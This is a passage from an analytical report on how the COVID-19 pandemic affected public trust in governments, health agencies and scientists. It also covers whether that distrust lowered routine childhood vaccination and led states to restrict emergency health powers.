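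Besides relying more on compulsion, Denmark had fewer deaths than Sweden, and its politicians led the response openly, starting with the prime minister's announcement of the lockdown. In another survey of both countries, 61% of Danes and 42% of Swedes trusted their government's handling of the pandemic, a gap of 19 points. The figures for the public health authority were 83% and 74%, a gap of 9 points. This suggests that political leadership mattered, since the gap would probably be larger for the agency if Swedes had mainly objected to their experts. They may instead have marked the government down for leaving so much to the agency, in which case technocratic crisis management reduced trust in the politicians.

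Trust also varied with people's opinion of the results. In spring 2021, 92% of those who thought the strategy had succeeded trusted the Public Health Agency, compared with 25% of those who thought it had failed. People can lose trust over restrictions they consider too weak, as well as over lockdowns they consider too harsh.

### Whether trust made voluntary policy possible

Sweden could probably rely on advice because its people already trusted the authorities. In 2020, David Nabarro of the World Health Organization called trust between leaders and citizens the key to the Swedish approach. The University of Gothenburg's *New study showing previous stabile confidence in institutions among Swedes* reports that this trust had stayed stable through 13 earlier national crises, with a few dramatic exceptions.

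Trust cannot explain why Sweden chose a voluntary strategy, since the Danes were at least as trusting and Denmark locked down. Sweden's choice had more to do with the law, the Public Health Agency's demand for evidence and the government's willingness to wait for it. High trust did not guarantee good results either. Research cited in Power (2023) links trust in politics and in other people to lower death rates, but Sweden was a clear exception in spring 2020.

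Trust may still have made the advice work better once the government had chosen it, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In Bargain and Aminjonov's European data, trust affected movement most where the rules were strictest, which suggests that it adds to the effect of rules more than it replaces them. Studies that follow the same people over time also find that confidence in government has only a tiny effect on compliance. High trust probably helped Sweden somewhat, but fear of the virus would have kept many people at home in any country.

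### What a low-trust country could copy

A government that few people trust can therefore expect some voluntary change in behaviour in the first weeks, while people are frightened. It should expect less once the danger seems to recede, because British surveys found that trust mattered to compliance mainly among people who were not very worried. Switching to compulsion would also be difficult, because in Germany people who distrusted the government reacted worst to compulsory measures.

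Some of what Sweden did, or should have done, doesn't depend on trust. People can follow "stay two metres apart" whatever they think of the agency that recommends it, and they can check whether others are doing it. Sweden also compensated workers for the first day of sick leave, which normally goes unpaid, so a cleaner with a cough lost less money by staying at home. The Commission still found that the advice suited an educated middle class with cars, computers and spare rooms better than people in crowded flats who had to take the bus to work. That problem would be larger in a poorer country, and officials could easily mistake it for distrust.

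A low-trust country could not copy the authority of an agency that 81% of the public trusted. It would need several credible messengers instead of one, and legal powers ready before the emergency in case advice failed. Within Sweden, only 29% of Sweden Democrat supporters trusted the Public Health Agency by 2021. A low-trust country would learn more from comparing how closely Sweden Democrat and Social Democrat supporters of the same age, income and town followed the agency's advice than from any comparison between Sweden and Italy.

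## How long lost trust lasts

Swedes trusted their government and parliament more in 2025 than in 2019, before the pandemic. Americans' confidence in scientists has not recovered in the same way. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, reports Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of US adults with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would serve the public was 87% in April 2020 and 77% in the survey published in January 2026. The share with a great deal of confidence dropped from about four in ten to 28%.

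Confidence in scientists fell in the first two years of the pandemic and was already at about today's level in December 2021. A temporary loss would have reversed in the four years since. April 2020 is a high starting point because the early rally in support was then near its peak, but Kikuchi reports that confidence is also lower than it was before the pandemic. At least a fair amount of confidence is expressed by 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans. Scientists still rank above business leaders and elected officials.

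### Trust in science around the world

Wellcome, a British health charity, based its latest Global Monitor (2026) on interviews with more than 140,000 people in 140 countries in 2025. It had asked the same questions in 108 of those countries in 2018 and 2020. The figures in the table come from Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind*.

| Share of people in 108 countries | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
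|---|---|---|---|
| Some or a lot of trust in science | 77% | 80% | 72% |
| Little or no trust in science | 13% | 13% | 19% |
| A lot of trust in scientists | 34% | 43% | 32% |

Strong trust in scientists fell by 11 points after 2020, but most of that drop reversed gains made since 2018. The share of people with little or no trust in science later rose by 6 points. That rise can't be the reversal of a temporary gain in trust, because the share did not change in 2020.

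Trust fell most among poorer people. Between 2018 and 2025, the share who trust science a lot fell by 8 points among people struggling to get by on their income but stayed at about 40% among those living comfortably, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in science ‘under pressure,’ global survey finds*. Resentment of expert rule does not obviously explain this difference, since rich and poor both lived under pandemic rules, although the rules may have been harder on poorer people. Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation blames unmet needs. In Kenya, for example, people who wanted a COVID-19 vaccine had to register online, and then vaccines were in short supply. Parts of Africa never had the rise in trust that other regions had in 2020, and Gitau says the pandemic did not change the trend there. Wellcome's Philippa Michael told reporters that the survey shows where trust has fallen but not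 why.

The share of Americans who thought that most people in their country benefited from science rose from 48% in 2018 to 57% in 2025, according to CIDRAP, while the global share fell from 42% to 37%. Americans seem able to see more benefit in science while having less confidence in scientists.

None of this amounts to a collapse in trust. A survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, found that average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. The University of Bath's *new global research reveals strong public trust in science* reports that 78% of respondents thought scientists were qualified, but only 57% thought they were honest and 56% thought they cared about people's well-being. People therefore doubted scientists' motives more than their competence. A single survey can't show whether trust was rising or falling. Tim Weninger,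 one of the survey's 241 contributors, told CIDRAP that the decline in Wellcome's figures was an "erosion" of trust and not a crisis.

### Why the young might not recover

Average trust in a country can recover while one generation's trust stays low. According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people form their political attitudes between roughly 18 and 25 and then mostly keep them. In the stock model described earlier, they would adjust their goodwill quickly at 20 and slowly at 40, so a government that failed them at 20 would have trouble regaining their goodwill later.

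The classic evidence comes from the sociologist Theodore Newcomb, who surveyed women at Bennington College in the United States in the 1930s and returned to them later. The beliefs they adopted as students persisted long afterwards, according to *Mishandled public health and other disasters erode young people’s trust in politicians* (City St George's, 2022).

Scholars disagree about the reason. Some follow the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who stressed a person's "fresh encounter" with new ideas and events. Others follow the psychologist Erik Erikson and argue that people this age are still working out who they are. Another explanation is that older people have had years to confirm what they already think. These explanations have different implications. If the effect depends on a first encounter, for instance, a 22-year-old who had already lived through one epidemic should react less to a second.

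The hypothesis also has less direct support than its popularity suggests. *Trust in Time*, a Lund University dissertation about trust in other people, notes that most research on how this trust develops uses data from adults, and that few studies have checked whether it is already stable in adolescence and early adulthood.

### Comparing generations after an epidemic

In *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) tested the hypothesis with Gallup interviews of about 750,000 people in 142 countries between 2006 and 2018. They matched these people to a database of epidemics since 1970. An outbreak enters the database if it kills at least ten people, affects at least a hundred, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help.

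For each person, the researchers took the share of the country's population that epidemics affected in each year when the person was 18 to 25, and averaged the eight shares. In simplified form, their main result is:

- Change in the chance of having confidence in the government = −1.592 × average share affected

The highest exposure in the data was 0.032, meaning that epidemics affected an average of 3.2% of the population a year for eight years. People with that exposure were 5.1 percentage points less likely to have confidence in their national government than people with none. They were 6.2 points less likely to approve of the country's leader and 7.2 points less likely to believe that elections were honest. About half of all respondents answered each of the three questions positively.

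These effects are for extreme exposure. If an epidemic affects 1% of a country's people in one year and none in the other seven, average exposure is 0.00125 and the predicted loss of confidence is 0.2 points.

Eichengreen and colleagues compared people who were different ages when an epidemic struck. Suppose a country had an epidemic in 1995, and in 2015 Gallup interviewed two cousins who had been 20 and 30 at the time. If people the younger cousin's age trust the government less than people the older cousin's age, and countries without an epidemic have no such gap, the researchers attribute the gap to the epidemic. In the strictest version, they compared only people interviewed in the same country and year, who were all judging the same government. The estimates shrank but remained statistically significant. That version can detect only the extra loss of trust among those who were young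 during the epidemic. If the epidemic had lowered both cousins' trust by 10 points, this comparison would show no effect.

To see how long the loss of trust lasts, the researchers repeated the analysis for successively older groups. Among people aged 26 to 35, typically interviewed nine years after their exposure, the effect was up to four times the average for all ages. It stayed about the same for groups up to six years older and then faded. Among people aged 36 to 45, typically interviewed 19 years after their exposure, it had nearly disappeared.

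These results show that lost trust lasts a long time, but not a lifetime. Vowles (2020) went further in a University of Sussex press release, *Young people's trust in government damaged long-term by COVID-19*, announcing that Generation Z would probably have less faith in elections and governments "for the rest of their lives". The estimates also compare different people at different ages rather than following the same people as they grow older. The older groups experienced their epidemics about a decade earlier on average, so some of the apparent fading may reflect milder outbreaks or better governments at that time.

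The effect was unusually specific, which makes general hardship a less likely cause. It appeared only for infectious diseases, and only when people were exposed to them in or close to their impressionable years, with a peak at ages 16 to 23. Exposed people trusted other people, the army, the banks and the media as much as unexposed people did. They were less likely to vote but more likely to demonstrate or sign a petition, so they had not simply lost interest in politics.

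Exposure reduced trust more than twice as much under weak governments, those that were divided, unpopular or short of support in the legislature. Flückiger and others found the opposite effect in their research on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Trust in the state rose more in regions with more Ebola, especially where the government responded well. Young people therefore seem to blame their government for how it handles an epidemic, not for the epidemic itself. But exposed people also had lower incomes and were less likely to have a job later in life, which may be why they trusted the government less.

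The result is ambiguous for the argument about expert rule. It supports premise 3, that lost trust lasts, but the researchers did not measure how much control experts had over the response. They would count a weak government that ignored its health agency the same as one that obeyed it.

### Trust in scientists and trust in science

*Revenge of the experts*, an earlier study by the same economists (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2021), looked more directly at trust in experts. It combined the same measure of exposure with answers to Wellcome's 2018 survey from more than 75,000 people in 138 countries. People with the highest exposure between the ages of 18 and 25 were 11 percentage points less likely to trust scientists than people with none. The average level of trust was 76%. The study's standard errors imply a plausible range of about 3 to 19 points for the difference. Exposure had no detectable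 effect on trust in science as an endeavor, or on trust in doctors and nurses.

The highest exposure lowered trust in scientists by about 14 points among people who had learned about science only at primary school or not at all, but there was no detectable loss among those who had learned about it at secondary school. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that experts contradict one another more in an epidemic, when they are under pressure to publish quickly, and that people unfamiliar with scientific argument mistake the disagreement for bias or dishonesty. This is a conjecture, because the study had no data on what scientists said in past epidemics.

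The two studies conflict on whether exposure lowered trust in health services. In the study of political trust, exposed people had less confidence in their country's health system, which the researchers took as a sign that these people blamed the government's medical response. In the study of scientists, exposure did not lower trust in hospitals and clinics. The studies used different surveys and questions, but the conflict weakens the case that bad health policy caused the loss of political trust.

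The study of scientists also bears on premise 4, that lost trust lowers later compliance. Parents most exposed to the epidemic were about 4 percentage points less likely to have vaccinated their children. Few other results connect an epidemic with compliance years later. However, the researchers did not show that distrust explained the difference. The same pattern could appear if an epidemic permanently closed village clinics.

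### From past epidemics to COVID-19

Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka (2020), in an early draft of *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, concluded that the coronavirus might leave a long-lasting political scar on Generation Z. The abstract that Eichengreen and colleagues published in 2024 omits this conclusion. In Axios' *The pandemic upended politics — twice* (2025), Saka still said that a government leaves "a deep scar" in the eyes of the young if it handles an epidemic especially badly.

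The epidemics in the data were very different from COVID-19. They included cholera, measles, meningitis and yellow fever, and many were small. Niger and Nigeria had 25 each, while no rich country in the sample had more than five. More than half of the people in the study of scientists had no exposure. In the draft, the loss of political trust appeared in democracies but not in autocracies, which is one reason to take the prediction seriously for Europe and North America. But the estimates come largely from countries with less government money and fewer doctors than Canada or Denmark had in 2020.

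The measure of exposure is an even bigger problem. The database counts people as affected if they need immediate help, such as food, shelter or medical treatment. The formula for confidence in government therefore gives completely different predictions for COVID-19 depending on who counts:

| Who counts as affected (illustrative shares) | Average exposure over eight years | Predicted loss of confidence |
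|---|---|---|
| 1% of the population, who needed urgent treatment | 0.00125 | 0.2 points |
| 50%, who caught the virus | 0.0625 | 10 points |
| 100%, who lived under restrictions | 0.125 | 20 points |

The last two rows also lie far outside the range of the data, which ends at 0.032. Young adults in 2020 were rarely seriously ill, and many suffered more from closed universities and lost jobs, which the database does not include.

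COVID-19 also reached almost every country at once. Eichengreen and colleagues control for year of birth, which removes any effect shared worldwide by people born in the same year, so their main estimates rely on epidemics that struck different countries at different times. If the pandemic had lowered the trust of 20-year-olds equally everywhere, this method would not detect the drop.

There is little direct evidence about people who were 18 to 25 in 2020. GenForward's *Many U.S. Young Adults Do Not Trust Political Institutions* (2026) reports a survey from October and November 2025, when this group was about 23 to 30. It attributes young Americans' distrust to perceived corruption, dislike of both main parties, worsening social services and the conduct of federal immigration agents, and does not list the pandemic as a cause. Edelman, a communications firm that sells advice on trust, reported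 in *COVID Is Still Happening for Young Adults* that nearly 70% of people aged 18 to 34 said COVID-19 guidelines had disrupted their lives at least moderately. That question does not measure distrust, and the sample includes people who were 13 in 2020.

A better test would measure how much less people who were 18 to 25 in 2020 trust the government than people ten years older do. It would then compare that gap with the gap between the same age groups before the pandemic, in countries that handled the virus well and in countries that handled it badly. Until someone does this, a lasting loss of trust among Generation Z is only a prediction.

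### People who grew up in a recession

If the 2008 financial crisis had a similar lasting effect, it should appear among people who were young when jobs were scarce. The best-known evidence for such an effect has not held up. *Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2009) compared Americans who entered adulthood in good and bad economic times in different regions. It reported that those who grew up in recessions were more likely to put success down to luck, wanted more redistribution of income and had less confidence in public institutions. It also reported that recessions affected people's beliefs for a long time.

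The Review of Economic Studies published a later version in 2014 and retracted it on 11 January 2023. The authors and editors wrote in the retraction notice that nobody could replicate the findings, probably because of an accidental coding error. The original code and data no longer exist, and a new analysis of very similar data did not support the results.

The study may still be right that people who were young in a recession favor redistribution. *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession* (Bietenbeck and Thiemann, 2023) reproduced that finding and got similar results after adding newer surveys. The results for the other outcomes were "less clear-cut", so the claim about confidence in institutions, the one that matters here, lacks reliable support.

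Both epidemic studies cite the retracted article as an example of the impressionable-years effect. The retraction does not directly undermine their estimates, which do not use the article's data, but it removes one of the better-known reasons to expect such effects. Algan and colleagues' finding that unemployment lowered political trust in Europe after 2008 also still stands, though it covers the crisis years and not what young people thought a decade later.

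### Three years or ten

The crises of 2008 and 2020 began 12 years apart. If a new emergency has a 1 in 12 chance of starting in any given year, there is a 23% chance that one will start within three years and a 58% chance within ten. A government that loses the public's trust will therefore usually regain it before the next emergency if recovery takes three years, but usually won't if it takes ten.

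When trust takes longer to recover, losses from successive emergencies are also more likely to overlap. Suppose each emergency lowers trust in a government by 10 points, all of which return at once at the end of a recovery period. With an emergency every 12 years on average, trust would average 2.5 points below normal if the recovery period were three years and 8.3 points below if it were ten. With ten-year recoveries, a government could handle each crisis no worse than before and still start many of them with less support.

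A loss confined to one generation would be harder to notice. The ages 18 to 25 cover eight of roughly sixty adult birth years. Even if everyone in that group lost 20 points of trust, about the largest effect that the study of past epidemics implies, the national average would fall by less than 3 points. Pollsters could easily attribute that drop to a change of president.

But those 20-year-olds become nurses, teachers and parents over the following decade. Trust has only a small effect on whether people comply with a single rule, so how long distrust lasts matters most for decisions that recur every year. If new parents distrust health advice for three years, three years' worth of babies are at risk of missing a vaccine. If the distrust lasts ten years, the oldest of those children will still be in school when the youngest start.

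## COVID-era distrust and routine childhood vaccination

Routine childhood vaccines protect against measles, polio and other diseases unrelated to COVID-19. If people who lost trust in health authorities during the pandemic then refused these older vaccines for their children, their distrust would have spread from one policy to another. Whether this happened is the main test of premise 4, that lost trust lowers later compliance. Childhood vaccination rates have fallen since 2019 in several rich countries, and measles has returned to North America, but other causes could explain much of the decline.

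### Vaccination since 2019

American states count how many kindergartners, mostly five-year-olds, have had both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The share fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to Georgetown CCF's *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). The share without documented vaccination rose from 4.8% to 7.6%, an increase of more than half. Much of the drop came early. *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage, United States* reports that coverage fell by 1 to 2 percentage points in 2020–21 and did not rebound when schools reopened. By 2024–25 it was 92.5%, according to CBS News' *Vaccination rates among kindergarteners fall as exemptions rise to all-time high*.

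The share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one vaccine rose later, from 2.5% in 2018–19 to 3.3% in 2023–24, 3.6% in 2024–25 and 4.2% in 2025–26. Medical exemptions did not increase, so the whole rise came from parents who gave religious or personal reasons. More than 5% of kindergartners now have an exemption in 24 states, which will struggle to reach the roughly 95% coverage a community needs to stop measles from spreading.

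Exemptions account for only part of the gap. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) reports about 280,000 kindergartners without proof of full MMR vaccination and about 155,000 exempt from one or more vaccines. So at least 125,000 of those without proof (45%) had no exemption. Some of their parents may have missed an appointment or lost the paperwork, and others may be putting off a vaccine they distrust.

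Global childhood vaccination coverage is close to its pre-pandemic level. UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) reports UNICEF and World Health Organization estimates that 85% of infants completed the three-dose vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2025. That is one percentage point below 2019, and coverage has stayed within a narrow range since 2009. For measles, 84% of children had a first dose and 77% a second. Coverage is above its 2019 level in South-East Asia and the Americas but still below it in Europe, Africa, the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Pacific. The largest changes often have little to do with trust in experts. In a single year, first-dose measles coverage rose by 22 points in Sudan as access to services improved and fell by 12 points in Syria.

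### The return of measles

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the measles elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia on 17 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). A country loses this status when the same strain circulates continuously for at least 12 months. Canada lost its status a year earlier.

The United States had 2,289 measles cases in 2025, according to HealthDay's *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions hit record high, new CDC data shows*. By mid-November 2026, the CDC had counted 5,412 for the year, the most since 1991 (Inquisitr, *PAHO panel finds US lost measles elimination status, KFF Health News reports*, 2026). States had reported 10 deaths (Contagion Live, *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years*, 2026). Canada (5,436) and Mexico (6,428) each had more cases than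 the United States in 2025 (PAHO, 2026).

Case counts are a poor measure of trust because an outbreak depends on whether the virus reaches a cluster of unvaccinated people. Of the 29 people who died of measles in the Americas in 2025, 22 were indigenous, and living far from a clinic may have mattered more than distrust in their cases.

Canada is a useful comparison because it did not share America's later change of health leadership. *Routine vaccination coverage at ages 2 and 7* uses records from four provinces and one territory. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of two-year-olds with one MMR dose fell from 89.5% to 82.5%, and the share of seven-year-olds with two doses fell from 86.3% to 75.6%. Coverage fell more in these places than in the United States. Canada has since stopped the outbreak through which it lost its measles-elimination status, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes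 Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026).

### Separating distrust from other causes

Each possible cause of the decline should leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | Pattern to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Missed appointments and disrupted services | A sharp drop in 2020, then catch-up, with normal coverage among babies born later |
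| Hesitancy older than COVID-19 | A decline that began before 2020 and did not speed up |
| Easier exemptions | Increases mainly in states that changed their rules |
| Misinformation | Larger drops among parents who saw more of it |
| Political leadership | A break in 2025, mainly in the United States |
| Distrust from the pandemic | Larger drops among parents whose own trust fell, even if they live next to a clinic |

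Missed vaccinations in American kindergarten figures could reflect disrupted services rather than distrust. Most children who started kindergarten in autumn 2025 were born in 2020, so their first MMR dose was due in 2021. A child who missed that appointment and never caught up would be counted as not fully vaccinated in the 2025–26 figures, even if the family hadn't lost any trust.

A change in state law is a weak explanation for the national rise in school vaccine exemptions. Texas made exemptions easier for parents to get in 2025, although more than half of the measles cases reported nationally by the middle of that year were there, according to Dayton Daily News' *National childhood vaccination rates fall again as exemptions set another record*. But exemptions rose in 41 states and the District of Columbia in 2025–26, far more places than one state's law could affect. There was also no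 broad public demand for looser rules. In the polls collected in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026), between 74% and 79% of Americans have supported school vaccine requirements since 2021. In 2026, 77% of Americans and 65% of Republicans supported them.

States set school vaccine requirements based on the federal government's recommended schedule. In January 2026, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the CDC cut the number of diseases on the universal childhood schedule from 17 to 11 (CIDRAP, *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*). A federal judge later temporarily blocked the changes. The changes came too late to affect children who had entered kindergarten the previous autumn.

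Kennedy's arrival in early 2025 may still have influenced those children's parents. Exemptions rose by 0.6 percentage points in 2025–26, twice the previous year's increase. But MMR coverage fell by only 0.1 points, and almost all of its decline since 2019–20 had already happened.

Misinformation is the hardest factor to separate from distrust because it can cause distrust. Suppose a father reads a false story that the CDC hid vaccine injuries, stops trusting the agency and cancels his daughter's vaccination appointment. This fits premise 4, that lost trust lowers compliance. But the CDC's conduct didn't cause him to lose trust, so the example doesn't support premise 2, that expert-led crisis management reduces public support.

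### Dutch siblings before and after the pandemic

The strongest evidence comes from the Netherlands. Pijpers, Haverkate and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on routine childhood vaccination uptake*, analysed the records of nearly 1.4 million children born from 2016 to 2024. By the age of six months, 96% of children born in 2019 had received a first dose of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and polio, compared with 93% of those born in 2021 and 89% of those born in 2024.

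Before the pandemic, uptake on this measure had been rising slightly. It dropped by about 1.1 percentage points when restrictions began and then kept falling. Closed clinics are unlikely to explain the fall among babies born in 2024, since restrictions had ended two years earlier. Few parents were merely late, as coverage was only 0.2 percentage points higher when the researchers checked again at nine months.

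A rule change makes the decline look larger than it is. Since January 2022, the Dutch register has recorded vaccinations only with parents' consent, so a vaccinated child whose parents refuse appears as unvaccinated. About 1.7% of parents refuse. Correcting for this would raise reported uptake among children born in 2024 to about 91%, still about five percentage points below the 2019 figure. Some of these parents may follow the state's medical advice but distrust the state enough to keep their child off its register.

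Pijpers and colleagues also compared siblings, which removes the influence of factors they share, such as their parents' religion or lifelong dislike of vaccines. Younger siblings miss vaccinations more often even in normal times, so the researchers adjusted for birth order, estimating its effect partly from families whose children all came due in the same period. In the simpler of their two models, a child due for the first dose during the pandemic had half the odds of vaccination of a sibling due before the pandemic, and a child due afterwards had 0.15 times the odds. The other model, which lets the effect of birth order vary between periods, gives odds ratios of 0.66 and 0.20.

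These large odds ratios come from a small share of families. Of 326,981 families with at least two children, 92% had vaccinated all of them and 4% none. The estimates depend only on the remaining 4%, who vaccinated some of their children but not others. These families were less often of Dutch origin than families that vaccinated every child, and the mothers had less education on average.

The comparison supports the claim that something that changed during or after the pandemic made some parents stop vaccinating, but it can't show that distrust was the cause. Pijpers and colleagues name several possible causes, including misinformation, reduced trust in government after fast-changing policies and restrictions, and concern about how quickly companies had developed the COVID-19 vaccines. Dutch parents' confidence in vaccines does seem to have fallen after the pandemic. But the share of children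 fully vaccinated against the same diseases by age two had already fallen before the pandemic, from above 95% for those born from 2005 to 2011 to 92.6% for those born in 2015.

The next step would be to link the register to surveys that asked the same parents about their trust before 2020 and after 2022. If distrust was the cause, parents whose trust fell should have skipped the younger child's vaccines more often than parents whose trust held steady.

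### Attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and parents' choices

Research that asks parents about COVID-19 vaccines directly has weaker designs. *Changing parental perceptions to childhood immunisations during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports three surveys of British parents and carers between 2020 and 2022. Attitudes to childhood vaccines became markedly more negative among people who had received fewer than three COVID-19 doses, which suggests a spillover from attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Yet concern about the MMR vaccine fell overall, and the researchers concluded that the recent decline in MMR uptake did not appear to be linked to parents' confidence in the vaccine. British uptake had already been falling for a decade.

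*Social Identities and Vaccine Exemptions in the United States* found that partisanship predicted non-medical exemptions until the researchers adjusted for religiosity and vaccine hesitancy. Partisanship could still influence exemptions through hesitancy. If a parent's party made her hesitant and her hesitancy led her to seek an exemption, adjusting for hesitancy would hide the party's influence.

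*Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* describes a problem that both studies have. A correlation between views of COVID-19 vaccines and views of childhood vaccines can't show which came first, and fear of needles or poor access to health care could affect both. Similarly, distrust may not explain the link that Eichengreen and colleagues found between exposure to past epidemics and lower childhood vaccination.

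In the Harvard and de Beaumont polls, the share of Americans who considered childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, the period when MMR coverage dropped most. It then fell to 63% in 2025 and 57% in 2026. Any spread of COVID-era distrust to childhood vaccines during the pandemic must have been concentrated in a minority too small to lower the national average.

### Two losses of trust in the CDC

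Trust in the CDC fell twice, for different reasons and among different people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Appendix* (2026) compares the center's own polls with those of the COVID States Project, a group of American universities. In the project's polls, the share of people who trusted the CDC at least somewhat to handle the outbreak fell by nearly 20 percentage points between April 2020 and the end of 2022. Part of that drop was probably the early surge in support wearing off.

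Annenberg's series began a year later, so it doesn't cover this loss. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Health Care Providers and Federal Health Agencies Items* (2026) reports how confident respondents were that the CDC provides trustworthy information. The question was about COVID-19 until early 2023 and about public health in general afterwards, but a test of both wordings found no significant difference.

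| Confidence in the CDC | April 2021 | June 2023 | Sept 2024 | Feb 2025 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very confident | 75% | 76% | 72% | 67% | 64% | 61% |
| Very confident | 36% | 31% | 29% | 23% | 16% | 13% |

The February 2025 survey closed three days before the Senate confirmed Kennedy, so confidence had begun to fall before he could change any policy. This early decline was probably a response to the change of president.

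The Harvard and de Beaumont polls show a second, steeper loss of trust. The share of Americans who trust the CDC's health recommendations stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, then fell to 50% in the poll published in June 2026. Only 12% trusted them a great deal, down from 38% a year earlier.

| Trust in the CDC's recommendations | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
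| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

The party gap may be exaggerated. In *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026), Annenberg's director, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, points out that the question came after two others about the periods before and during the Trump administration, which makes partisan answers more likely. Annenberg's smaller drop, from 72% to 61%, may be more accurate.

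Republicans had lost trust earlier. The head of the health research organization KFF, quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Poll Finds Public Trust in CDC At Its Lowest Point* (2026), said that 90% of them had trusted the CDC six years before. The poll questions differ, but a fall from 90% to 63% by spring 2025 is too large for differences in wording to explain.

Only the loss of trust among Republicans fits the fear that expert-led crisis management reduces trust. After 2025, 68% of Americans agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health agencies' recommendations. In a February 2026 poll, 67% had confidence in the agencies' career scientists and 43% in their leaders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026). Most people who lost trust in this period seem to have wanted the experts to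 have more influence.

### How much of the decline distrust could explain

A rough calculation limits the possible effect of the first loss. Devine and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.18 between trust in public health authorities and COVID-19 vaccination. If the same correlation held for childhood vaccines and was entirely causal, the effect of lost trust would be:

- Change in coverage = 0.18 × (spread of vaccination ÷ spread of trust) × change in trust

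The spreads are standard deviations, about 0.21 for a vaccine that 95% of children get and 0.43 for an agency that 75% of adults trust. A 20-point loss of trust would then lower coverage by about 1.8 points, and the American decline was 2.8 points. But studies that followed the same people over time found that trust had less than a third of the effect that comparisons between different people suggest. At a third of the effect, the loss of trust would explain about 0.6 points of the decline.

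The formula does not fit the second loss of trust. It predicts that Annenberg's 11-point drop in confidence would lower coverage by about one point and Harvard's 27-point drop by 2.4 points, but MMR coverage fell by 0.1 points in 2025–26. Most of the children counted had probably been vaccinated before 2025, so a larger drop may yet follow. It may not, however, because the people who lost trust were mainly Democrats, 96% of whom consider childhood vaccines at least somewhat safe, and they turned against an agency that had begun to recommend fewer vaccines. Parents who distrust the CDC for that reason are unlikely to skip their children's measles vaccination.

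### Trust in doctors

Parents usually get vaccine advice from a doctor or nurse, and most still trust theirs. In Annenberg's polls, 88% of Americans were confident in their own health care provider in September 2024 and 87% in August 2026, while confidence in the CDC fell by 11 points. The first loss of trust also affected doctors somewhat. In the COVID States polls, trust in hospitals and doctors fell by only 6 points between 2020 and 2022, but the share of people who trusted them "a lot" fell by 22 points.

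Parents can follow their doctors when doctors and the CDC disagree, which limits how far COVID-era distrust spills over into routine childhood vaccination. In a March 2026 poll covered in CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026), 35% of Americans had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main organization of children's doctors, than in the CDC, while only 8% had more confidence in the CDC.

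Exemptions rose despite people's trust in their doctors. Measles control depends on vaccinating the last few percent of families, and about 8% of Americans have no confidence in their provider, nearly twice the share of kindergartners with an exemption. The share of Americans without confidence has hardly grown since 2023, so the new exemptions may come from people who already distrusted doctors and only recently acted on it, or from people who trust their own doctor on everything except vaccines.

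## Laws that cut emergency powers after the crisis

A legislature can bar health officials from giving orders, which goes further than individuals skipping a vaccine because they distrust those officials. If lost support leads to such laws, premise 4 (that lost trust lowers later compliance or removes later powers) could be true even if most people still obey.

Between January 2021 and 20 May 2022, American state legislators introduced 1,531 bills to change emergency health powers, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) at Temple University. They enacted 191 of them in 43 states and the District of Columbia, seven over a governor's veto. Sixty-five laws in 25 states limited emergency authority, while 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health. *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022) uses a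 narrower definition and counts 21 states that restricted emergency orders by governors or state health officials.

NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reports that more than half of states have changed their public health powers, and that at least 15 laws in 11 states restrict the declaration of health emergencies. Legislators in at least eight states were still considering bills to cut emergency powers in 2025, according to ASTHO, which represents state health officials.

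Some of these laws remove or restrict specific powers. Florida, Oklahoma and Texas cut back the authority to require masks, and Kansas and Utah restricted quarantine or isolation. Other laws leave officials' powers in place but give legislators a vote on how long officials can use them.

### Pennsylvania and Ohio

In 2020 Pennsylvania's governor, the Democrat Tom Wolf, could declare a disaster for 90 days and then renew the declaration. The Republican-controlled legislature passed a resolution to end the COVID-19 declaration, but the state's supreme court ruled that the governor must have the chance to veto it, and Wolf vetoed it in July 2020. Legislators then proposed two constitutional amendments, which need approval in two consecutive legislative sessions and a public vote, but not the governor's signature.

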